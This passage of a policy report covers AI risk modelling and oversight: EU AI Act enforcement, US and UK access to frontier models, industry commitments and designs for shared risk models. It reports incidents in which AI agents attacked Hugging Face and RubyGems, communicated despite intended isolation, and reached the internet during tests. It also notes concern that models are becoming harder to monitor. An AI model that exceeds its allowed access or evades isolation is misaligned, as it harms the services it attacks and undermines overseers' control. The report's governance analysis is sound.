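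The Commission could make the standard clearer without rewriting the code. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret the rules on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, which includes a detailed checklist. A similar study of Measure 3.3 could set minimum requirements, such as a written account of the path to harm, a range for every probability and a list of the most important assumptions, and still leave companies free to use better methods.

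### The AI Office's own risk models

The AI Office is hiring outside experts to help it challenge the companies' assessments. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a tender notice that shares its name with the law, divides the work into six lots. Four cover the code's compulsory risks, and a fifth covers "sociotechnical" risks. In each of these five, the contractor organises workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. The results guide the choice of tests, including new ones that only the Commission will see. The sixth lot pays for software to test AI agents.

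*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announced that a group led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had won the lot on CBRN weapons. The group includes SaferAI and SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. The work will last three years. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it will attack AI models to find their weaknesses.

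SecureBio (2026) will adapt existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for scenarios not yet covered. It will also compare AI models' results with those of human experts. This could help with a problem in the forecasting studies, where a test score did not translate into a probability of an epidemic. If the workshops produce the risk model first, the contractors can choose tests that measure its most uncertain steps.

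The code also gives the AI Office a way to get its scenarios to companies. Signatories must take into account relevant information from the office when they identify risks, and must use it again when they model those risks. If the office sent out its workshop scenarios and companies reported their results for each one, the two sides would have shared assumptions, as defined at the start of this report.

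This exchange would not automatically include secret intelligence, so EU governments would have to supply it separately. The code suggests that companies gather background evidence through web searches, literature reviews, incident databases and expert interviews, which are unlikely to reveal how many hostile groups are seeking a pathogen.

### Contractors who also advise developers

Few organisations know enough about both AI and biological weapons to do this work, and developers want their help too. According to the Future of Life Institute, SecureBio was among the outside experts who helped xAI define the five steps it considers critical to developing a biological or chemical weapon. SecureBio has also won a contract to develop tests for the US government's AI testing centre.

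Working with developers gives a contractor practical knowledge of how AI models behave and how safeguards fail. But it creates a financial conflict of interest if the contractor hopes for more work from a company whose model it has to assess. The contractor could also leak the Commission's private tests to a developer.

A contractor can also spread a mistake without any improper motive. Suppose it wrongly believes that growing a virus is the hardest step for an attacker. A developer follows its advice and builds safeguards around that step, and the AI Office concentrates its tests there too. The company's risk model and the regulator's would agree, and both would omit an easier route. A conflict-of-interest form would not reveal this error, but a second team that had advised neither side might.

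The EU's rules are stricter for some outside experts than for others. Evaluators a developer hires under the code must not depend on it financially, operationally or through its management. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop, planned for July, on how independent and qualified these evaluators should be. The workshop did not cover experts the Commission appoints. Under rules from the European Commission (2025), members of the Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office, should be independent of every AI provider and publish declarations of interest. The tender notice contains no such condition for contractors, although their contracts may.

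Requiring contractors to be completely independent of the industry would exclude many of the people who understand the subject. A more workable rule would bar contractors from assessing a developer that has recently paid them, and bar staff who write private tests from advising any developer on the same risk. If the Commission published the contractors' recent clients, the public could check whether they were following the first part of the rule.

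### Enforcement since August 2026

An amendment to the AI Act postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to 高 (Gao, 2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, on the Chinese business site Yicai. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models still began on schedule on 2 August 2026.

According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint others to test it, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers, so it has more power to obtain full and accurate evidence than METR, which takes part by invitation.

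The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the office's AI safety unit and assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the rules for systemic risk. With four compulsory risks per company, the office would have 20 to 60 risk assessments to check. Companies also update their reports at least every six months for their most capable models if those models have changed.

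Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of the most capable models. According to Cornelißen, more than 30 companies received them. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was also testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These tests give the EU its own evidence of what the models can do, but not of how likely harm is.

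The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's incidents then became the first big test of the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission later asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments after the incidents and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December, it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), though officially it was still assessing the companies' replies.

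The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act exempts research and both sets of incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such research. Signatories to the code are supposed to assess risks throughout development, but a voluntary code can't widen the law. If the exemption applies, the Commission may be unable to enforce risk assessment at the stage where the Hugging Face attack began.

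Reporting of precursors is also incomplete. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. In September, researchers revealed that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a service for sharing software. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had not formally reported the attack to the AI Office. The Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. An analyst who relied only on formal reports would undercount such attacks.

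None of the enforcement steps reported so far has involved comparing a company's risk model with one from the AI Office's workshops. Three civil society groups complained in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. The model reports alone may not be enough for verification, because companies must describe the results of their risk modelling but don't have to hand over a working model whose inputs an official could change. The AI Office would need to use its power to request more.

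A useful comparison would require both sides to estimate the same quantities. Suppose a company and the AI Office both expect 20 serious attempts a year to make a pathogen using a particular AI model. The company thinks the model turns 1 failure in 2,000 into a success, or one extra success a century. The AI Office puts the figure at 1 in 200, or one extra success a decade. They disagree only about uplift, so a larger laboratory trial could help to settle the question. If the company had reported only that the risk was "unlikely", the AI Office could not tell where the two risk models differed.

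## Government access to company evidence in the United States and Britain

Unlike the European Commission, the American and British governments have no general legal power to demand evidence from AI developers. They mostly depend on what companies agree to show them, though American officials have pressured companies in ways that make some of this agreement not entirely voluntary.

### Thirty days with a new model

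In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements let a new centre in the Commerce Department test the companies' major models before and after release, and provided for joint safety research. The centre later became CAISI and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Such agreements are voluntary, and a company that signs one can later leave it.

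President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 extended this approach by allowing developers to offer the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing".

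Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests, but too short for some of the work that a risk model needs. The Active Site trial gave novices eight weeks in the laboratory, and METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to estimate how much the company's research had sped up. A government that wants a risk estimate within a month must therefore build most of the risk model beforehand, including estimates of the number of likely attackers and the strength of public defences. Testers could then add the new AI model's results.

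### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration reportedly finished the framework for this testing in early August but did not publish it. In September the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking to see it (ARI 2026). The signatories included the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see it before writing its own rules.

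Because of this secrecy, outsiders also can't tell whether officials ask for a probability of harm or only for test scores. The test questions may have to stay secret so that developers can't train models to fail them, but the government could still publish the method.

The framework may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and the administration did not clear a broad launch until July. The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but fears that a president could use the same secret process to favour one company over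 another.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models by attacking them. The NSA could also combine its test results with intelligence about foreign hackers, which few other testers could do. But if it has built a risk model this way, nobody outside can check it, or tell whether the government held back an AI model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

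### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out its four points. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

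Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories had already adopted several of these practices. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but Duball found in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no means of enforcing it had been announced. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment as a step towards self-regulation that leaves some questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

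The commitment does little for joint modelling, because the evidence goes to the company's board and the government has no right to see it. An audit of controls is also narrower than a risk model. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents, so an audit might have found that they could communicate before they attacked Hugging Face, but it would not have estimated what 1,200 agents could do together.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body of their own. It would help risk modellers most by setting a common definition of an incident. If one company counts every unauthorised login by an AI agent and another counts only those that cause damage, nobody can add or compare their figures. The nuclear industry's institute, INPO, solved a similar problem with its equipment records, but the utilities that founded it already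 needed licences from the NRC. The three AI developers would have no regulator to object if their definitions left out their most embarrassing failures.

### Who CAISSI answers to

CAISSI is the obvious US body to host a shared risk model, but it is small and its independence is in doubt. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November, cited two anonymous former officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science and cyber advisers.

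Some people see an advantage in this, since officials closer to the president may get more attention and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It has had no permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months. The director before that lasted only days. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry.

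Readers of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study could see that its executive summary was more reassuring than its calculations because they had the full report. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, so the public would have nothing to check against if someone changed one of its findings. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped.

### What Britain's institute can see

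Britain has more testers than the United States but hardly more legal power. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in April that AISI had tested more than 30 models, working closely with the companies to examine safeguards and suggest improvements (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). AISI exists to build an evidence base for government decisions. It has also commissioned a review of its own risk-assessment methods, which is sensible because an error in them would affect its judgement of every company it tests.

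Some of AISI's results are useful inputs for a risk model. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a September statement, reported AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the length grows about fivefold in a year, so a risk model of cyberattacks that relies on last year's tests is badly out of date.

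In the autumn, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their work with AISI, after hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, including no legal powers to obtain access to models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, and no compulsory incident reporting. The committee praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

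Another gap on the list, at least as important for risk modelling, is that Britain has not defined which harms are acceptable or set any risk thresholds. If AISI estimated that a model added a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a deadly epidemic, there would be no rule for deciding whether that was too high, so ministers and the company would have to argue about the estimate and the standard at the same time. The committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept. It also suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. This would give companies a reason to work out how their products could cause harm, though they might still do so without estimating probabilities.

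Another Commons committee had already raised the problem of access in May 2024, when it urged the next government to name any developer that broke the agreement made at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to submit models for testing before release (Wired-Gov). When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get legal powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. In September 2026 Narayan (2026) told the committee only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

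Legal powers would also have limits because, as the committee acknowledges, American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but this would not help much with a model that a company uses only internally in California. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model of this kind.

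The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should become independent of ministers but should not become a regulator, because that would damage its standing as a trusted technical body. Aviation offers some support for this, since pilots report their mistakes to NASA rather than to their regulator, the FAA. However, the argument is about who should hold regulatory powers, so another body could order a company to provide access and leave the testing to AISI.

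### The cryptography findings

In 2026 companies warned the US government about a danger that, as far as the public record shows, it had not asked about. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Commerce Department's centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Private talks had been going on since the summer.

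VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. According to Digg's summary of a New York Times report, the NSA also wanted to limit further research to a small team coordinating with the agency. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

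In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. But they announced no pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. It is unclear whether any company refused the request in private.

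A joint risk model could have clarified this disagreement. In an invented example, a foreign power has a 10 per cent chance each year of finding the weaknesses by itself. If the companies pause, banks and governments take five years to replace the old encryption, and the foreign power has a 41 per cent chance of finding the weaknesses before they finish. If research continues, new evidence persuades everyone to finish in three years, but the foreign power could also steal the work. If the chance of theft is 3 per cent a year, the total risk is 33 per cent, and continuing is safer. If it is 10 per cent a year, the total risk is 47 per cent, and pausing is safer. The two options are equally risky when the yearly chance of theft is about 7 per cent.

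The companies know how well they protect their research and how quickly it is moving, while the NSA knows more about foreign spies and code-breakers, so neither side could complete this calculation alone. The public statements contain no such estimate, so outsiders know that the two sides disagreed about a pause but cannot tell which number they disagreed about.

The NSA acted on the evidence by issuing a public warning sooner than the companies had expected, along with guidance on moving to the new standards. Even so, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the companies and the administration coordinated their statements.

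### Test results and missing models

None of these arrangements has publicly produced a risk model.

| Arrangement | What it is known to produce | What a risk model would still need |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's testing agreements | Test results, no longer published | Evidence on attackers and on harm |
| The June order's framework | Early access, through a process that is secret | A published method and risk threshold |
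| The Joint Commitment | Audits of a company's own controls | Any evidence from government |
| AISI's testing | Test results and advice on safeguards | Agreed scenarios and a risk threshold |
| The cryptography talks | A warning and practical guidance | The chance of theft or rival discovery |

Intelligence agencies may have secret models that fill some of these gaps, but the companies and AISI could not correct those models unless the agencies shared their assumptions. The American group that coordinates on software flaws found by AI is similarly limited because it exchanges findings without estimating the probability of attacks.

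### What the bills in Congress would add

By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how the regulator would get its evidence.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act provides for evaluations but sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator could have results without a fixed standard to judge them by. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would give the company a strong reason to supply evidence. But the regulator would get a risk model only if it asked for one. Otherwise, companies could routinely apply with just a set of test scores.

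The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could watch how a company tests and uses its models before release, the stage that an approval rule is most likely to miss. They might also learn about failed safeguards that never appear in a formal report. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every five months, the rate AISI reports, it would grow about twelvefold in that time.

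The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to come with compulsory disclosure and court review. A judge would need to see why officials thought a model was dangerous, which would push the officials to explain in writing how it could lead to harm. The company could then challenge that explanation.

### Access by consent or by law

Voluntary access is quick to arrange, and it gives testers help from the company's engineers, who know the model best and can often get it to do things that outsiders with the same access cannot. If a company provides only what the law requires, testers may underestimate what its model can do.

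Voluntary access may also lead companies to tell the government more. Suppose a developer searches thoroughly for dangerous abilities, finds ten and tells the government about eight. If every finding brought a penalty or a delay, it might search less thoroughly, find five and report all five. The government would then learn of three fewer abilities, even though the developer had fully complied with the law.

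When testing depends on consent, companies choose what the government sees. For example, developers might produce 20 models in a year, four of them with a serious flaw, and submit 15 for testing. If they hold back three of the four flawed models, testers will find a flaw in one model out of 15, or 7 per cent, when the true share is 20 per cent. More careful testing of those 15 would not correct the error. Voluntary testing also puts companies that cooperate at a disadvantage, because a company that waits a month for the government can lose customers to one that does not, whereas a legal requirement would delay both.

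The cryptography case is weaker evidence of goodwill than it first appears, because when Anthropic and OpenAI reported their alarming discovery, they were dealing with a government that had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market in June and delayed one of OpenAI's. A power to demand documents would not have been enough either, since officials can't demand a finding they don't know exists. A duty to report serious dangers would cover such discoveries, and it would apply equally to companies with less to fear from Washington.

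## Who should build, check and see a joint AI risk model

A duty to report dangerous findings would bring more of them to governments, but someone would still have to turn them into a risk model, and someone else would have to check it. Researchers have proposed several ways to divide this work.

### Three designs

In the design that Touzet and colleagues outline, AI developers build the risk model, independent experts audit it, and a regulator compares the result with a threshold before allowing a release. This puts the burden of proof on the company that knows the AI system best and profits from it. The weak point is the choice of auditor. Suppose five qualified auditors would estimate the yearly risk from a system at 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 2 and 5 in 10,000, and the threshold is 1 in 10,000. A company that knows their views and can choose its auditor will always pass, but with a random auditor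 it would fail two times in five. Jackson and colleagues list random assignment of auditors as a priority for research. The developer would also need a government's help to estimate the number of attackers.

A public body could build the model instead. Britain's National Risk Register already does something similar for other hazards, scoring threats from pandemics to cyberattacks on common scales of likelihood and impact. A public body can use classified evidence and compare rival companies, but it would still depend on developers for much of its data. The Reactor Safety Study also showed that the public has little trust in a government that models a technology it wants to promote. The EU is trying a variant in which contractors build risk models for the AI Office.

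In a third design, several groups build rival models and a panel compares them, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for climate science. Jackson and colleagues report that experts at their workshop liked the idea but knew its faults. The IPCC works by consensus, so governments that prefer low estimates can press for them, and its reports have understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of the models' projections. AI developers and their governments would have similar reasons to want low estimates. An AI panel could resist this pressure by publishing every model's estimate. If three models put a risk at 0.1, 1 and 5 per cent a year, an agreed figure of "about 1 per cent" would hide that one team expects a disaster every 20 years on average.

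Weather forecasters combine rival models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. They can do this because they check their models against the actual weather every day. An AI panel would have no such record for catastrophes, so it would have to weight the models largely by judgement.

Governments could combine these designs. A developer could model what its AI system can do and how its safeguards fail, while a public body models the attackers and the damage. Rival teams could then check the combined model, and they should write their own scenarios. The Fed and the banks each modelled the same recession scenario, which gave little protection when that scenario was badly chosen.

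### What 22 experts agreed and disagreed on

The workshop brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They recommended that no organisation should audit a developer it has previously provided services to. They also supported "tiered" disclosure, in which different audiences see different amounts of detail, and legal protection for people who report dangers in good faith.

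They wanted a neutral centre for sharing information, independent of both government and industry, and cited NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as an example. But NASA is a government agency, though it doesn't regulate airlines. MITRE, the non-profit company that holds the airlines' flight data, is closer to what they described.

Participants generally thought that updates to a risk model should be triggered by new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, or the discovery that an assumption is false. Modellers would keep a list of their assumptions, with the evidence for each, so that they could see which ones a new finding undermines. The experts did not agree on how often to update. Somebody has to declare that a trigger has occurred, and a developer about to launch a product has a reason to delay doing so, so a fixed deadline,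 such as the six months in the EU's code of practice, would be a useful backstop.

The experts also disagreed about how detailed a risk model should be. A detailed model can represent more of the links between steps, but many participants doubted that the data could support it. Some distrusted AI models that play the part of human experts, while others wanted to test them because qualified people are scarce. Some participants argued that developers should have to produce at least a basic risk model, which outsiders would then challenge or extend. Participants did not settle what standard of proof a model of unprecedented events should meet.

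### The data and the obstacles

The table lists the main evidence that a working joint model would need.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Main obstacle | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of what AI systems can do, including unreleased ones | Developers, government testers | Trade secrecy; results could guide attackers | Require full results for the regulator; publish a summary |
| Misuse attempts and blocked requests | Developers, cloud companies | Customers' privacy | Share monthly counts by type, without names or conversations |
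| Near misses and failed safeguards | Developers | Fear of lawsuits | Protect prompt, honest reports |
| Number and skill of hostile groups | Intelligence agencies | Classification | Give modellers a range, and let cleared reviewers check it |
| Weak points in power grids and hospitals | Operators, governments | Security; fear of liability | Run this part of the model inside government |
| Losses from past attacks | Victims, insurers | Privacy; commercial confidentiality | Collect combined figures, as the US terrorism insurance programme does |
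| Plans for more capable AI systems | Developers | Trade secrecy; competition law | Tell the regulator but not rivals |

Workshop participants suggested that outsiders may often find a risk model's structure (its steps and how they connect) more useful than its exact numbers, which are more sensitive. The public could therefore see the structure, vetted experts could see the numbers, and cleared officials could see the intelligence behind them. For biological weapons, even the structure may be too dangerous to publish.

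Published results can also reveal secret inputs. The public ransomware model described earlier assumes 10 gangs and estimates that they cause about $102 million in harm a year. If an intelligence agency changed only the number of gangs and published a new total of $204 million, anyone could work out that it had counted 20. The agency could instead publish a wide range, or only whether the total exceeds a threshold, but outsiders would then be less able to check its work.

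Legal protection for reports, often called a safe harbour, needs limits too. A law could stop courts from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it, but still let victims sue using other evidence. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) separates compulsory reports of defined critical incidents from protected sharing of near misses and warning signals. This makes sense because a company should not earn protection by reporting what the law already requires. But the law has to define a critical incident, or companies will be tempted to call their worst failures near misses. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from a Geneva security policy centre, suggests a definition that includes stolen AI models, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and failed biological safeguards, with about 72 hours to report them.

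### What rivals may tell each other

American competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to fix prices or limit output, whatever their motive. For most other cooperation, courts apply the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Safety is not an automatic defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

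Under these principles, sharing past counts of misuse attempts or technical details of a failed safeguard should carry little legal risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission took a similar view of sharing technical information about cyber threats. Sharing release dates, prices and plans for training new models is much riskier, because rivals could use them to slow down together.

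The 2026 dispute was mainly about a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so they could slow development together. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down.

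In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked competition experts whether such agreements needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards under the cover of safety.

Companies need much less antitrust leeway to build a joint risk model than to agree to slow down AI development. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Legal uncertainty can still deter them, and Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill meant to protect legitimate work on security risks in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according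 to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

A quicker option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a specific plan. The companies could ask for one that covers a neutral data centre. The centre would have to be careful even with combined figures. If it reports 900 blocked attempts at three developers, a developer that blocked 200 knows that the other two together blocked 700. With only two developers, it would know its rival's exact figure. A regulator that collects the data under a legal duty avoids most of these problems because the companies need not agree with one another, but it must still avoid passing one company's plans to another.

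### Checking a model of events that have not happened

AI modellers cannot check their predictions of catastrophe against past cases, as flood modellers can with flood records, because no AI catastrophe has happened and their work aims to prevent one. They can still test parts of a risk model.

A sensitivity test changes one input at a time to see whether the answer changes. Suppose a regulator's threshold is a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an epidemic. A risk model assumes one attempt a year, a 1 in 1,000 chance that it produces a usable pathogen, and a 20 per cent chance that the pathogen then spreads, which gives a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000. If the number of attempts could be twice as high and the chance of spread could be 40 per cent, the two changes together raise the risk to 1 in 1,250, still below the threshold. But if the chance of producing the pathogen could be 1 in 100, that change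 alone raises the risk to 1 in 500. Better evidence on this step could change the regulator's decision, so research money should go there. The test cannot reveal a scenario that the modellers left out.

Experiments can check single steps in the model. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a trial's result with the model's estimate before adding the new data. Modellers should write down their prediction beforehand, because a result can easily seem unsurprising afterwards. For example, forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory with AI. A modeller who had used their forecast could have corrected it after the trial, without waiting for an attack.

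Outsiders can also check a model by counting precursors. For example, a model might put the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year because it expects 10 near misses a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. If near misses occur independently, there is an 8 per cent chance of seeing 15 or more in a year, so that count would be weak evidence against the model. The chance of seeing 20 or more is 0.3 per cent, so that count would mean something was almost certainly wrong. However, a search can miss incidents, and Anthropic's first search missed one in four. Counting near misses also cannot test the estimate that 1 in 10,000 becomes a catastrophe.

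Modellers can also compare rival models and trace any disagreement to the assumption that causes it. Jackson and colleagues think confidence should rise when models agree, but it should rise only to the extent that the teams worked from different evidence. Two models that rely on the same test scores and the same panel of experts will agree even if both are wrong.

### Who sets the threshold?

Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. In all four, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that their products meet the standard. AI developers mostly set their own limits. This is hard to defend, because a developer earns the profits from a release while the public bears much of the risk. Modellers can estimate how much risk a safeguard removes, but they have no special authority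 to decide how much risk to accept in return for better medicines or faster growth. That is a political choice, so an elected legislature should make it or give a regulator clear instructions for making it.

A threshold can be a number or a rule. The American nuclear regulator uses figures such as one large release of radioactive material per million reactor-years. British nuclear operators must instead reduce risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. The British approach depends less on exact probabilities and keeps up the pressure to improve. On its own, it could allow a very dangerous AI system whose remaining risks were expensive to reduce, so it would work best combined with a fixed upper limit on risk.

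Legislators would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each AI system or to all of them together. If 30 systems are each allowed to add a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, the total is about 1 in 330. Legislators would also need to decide which part of an uncertain estimate counts. Righetti's central estimate of 1 per cent a year for one bioterrorism scenario would fall below a 2 per cent threshold, but the upper end of the range, 13 per cent, would exceed it. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may require cautious, upper-end estimates.

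### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters have no past AI catastrophes to count, as insurers count fires, and no tested theory to calculate from, as astronomers have for an asteroid's path. They must rely on personal judgement, and a good record on elections is weak evidence that someone can predict an event that has never happened. The argument is strongest for loss of control and human extinction, and weakest for ransomware, where at least the baseline is based on real crimes.

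The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme shows how to certify a dangerous machine without such numbers. Touzet and colleagues explain that a submarine needs "objective quality evidence", meaning facts that somebody can verify by observation, measurement or test. Without it, the Navy does not certify the submarine, however well the builders did their work. The programme also separates design, control of materials, and construction and testing, so that inspectors can check each independently. When a new hazard, such as lithium-ion battery fires, lacks this evidence, submarine engineers do use probabilities, but to improve the design, not to certify it.

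An AI regulator could copy this for some safeguards. It could demand proof that a test computer has no route to the internet, or that a shutdown system worked when last tested. An inspector might have found the configuration error that connected Anthropic's models to the internet during tests. But SUBSAFE aims only to keep the hull watertight and make sure the boat can recover from flooding. Nobody can yet produce comparable evidence that an advanced AI system will never help to make a pathogen. If regulators applied the rule to every danger, they would have to stop all releases of such systems. Some people would welcome that, but it is a decision about how much risk to accept, and anyone who rejects it needs another way to judge the remaining danger.

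Many decisions require only a ranking of the options. Suppose three models estimate the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, but in all three, screening DNA orders would remove half the risk and better AI filters would remove a fifth. A ministry that can afford only one should choose screening, whichever model is right. It could not use the ranking to decide whether screening is worth a billion dollars, because the benefit is a hundred times greater in the first model than in the last.

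Other decisions need only a lower bound on the risk. Since no risk model includes every scenario, Jackson and colleagues suggest that many of today's estimates may effectively be lower bounds. A regulator can act without knowing about the missing scenarios if those in the model already add up to more than its threshold, but it learns little about whether the system is safe if they add up to less. The lower bound fails if modellers have overestimated the scenarios they included, as the forecasters did with the novices.

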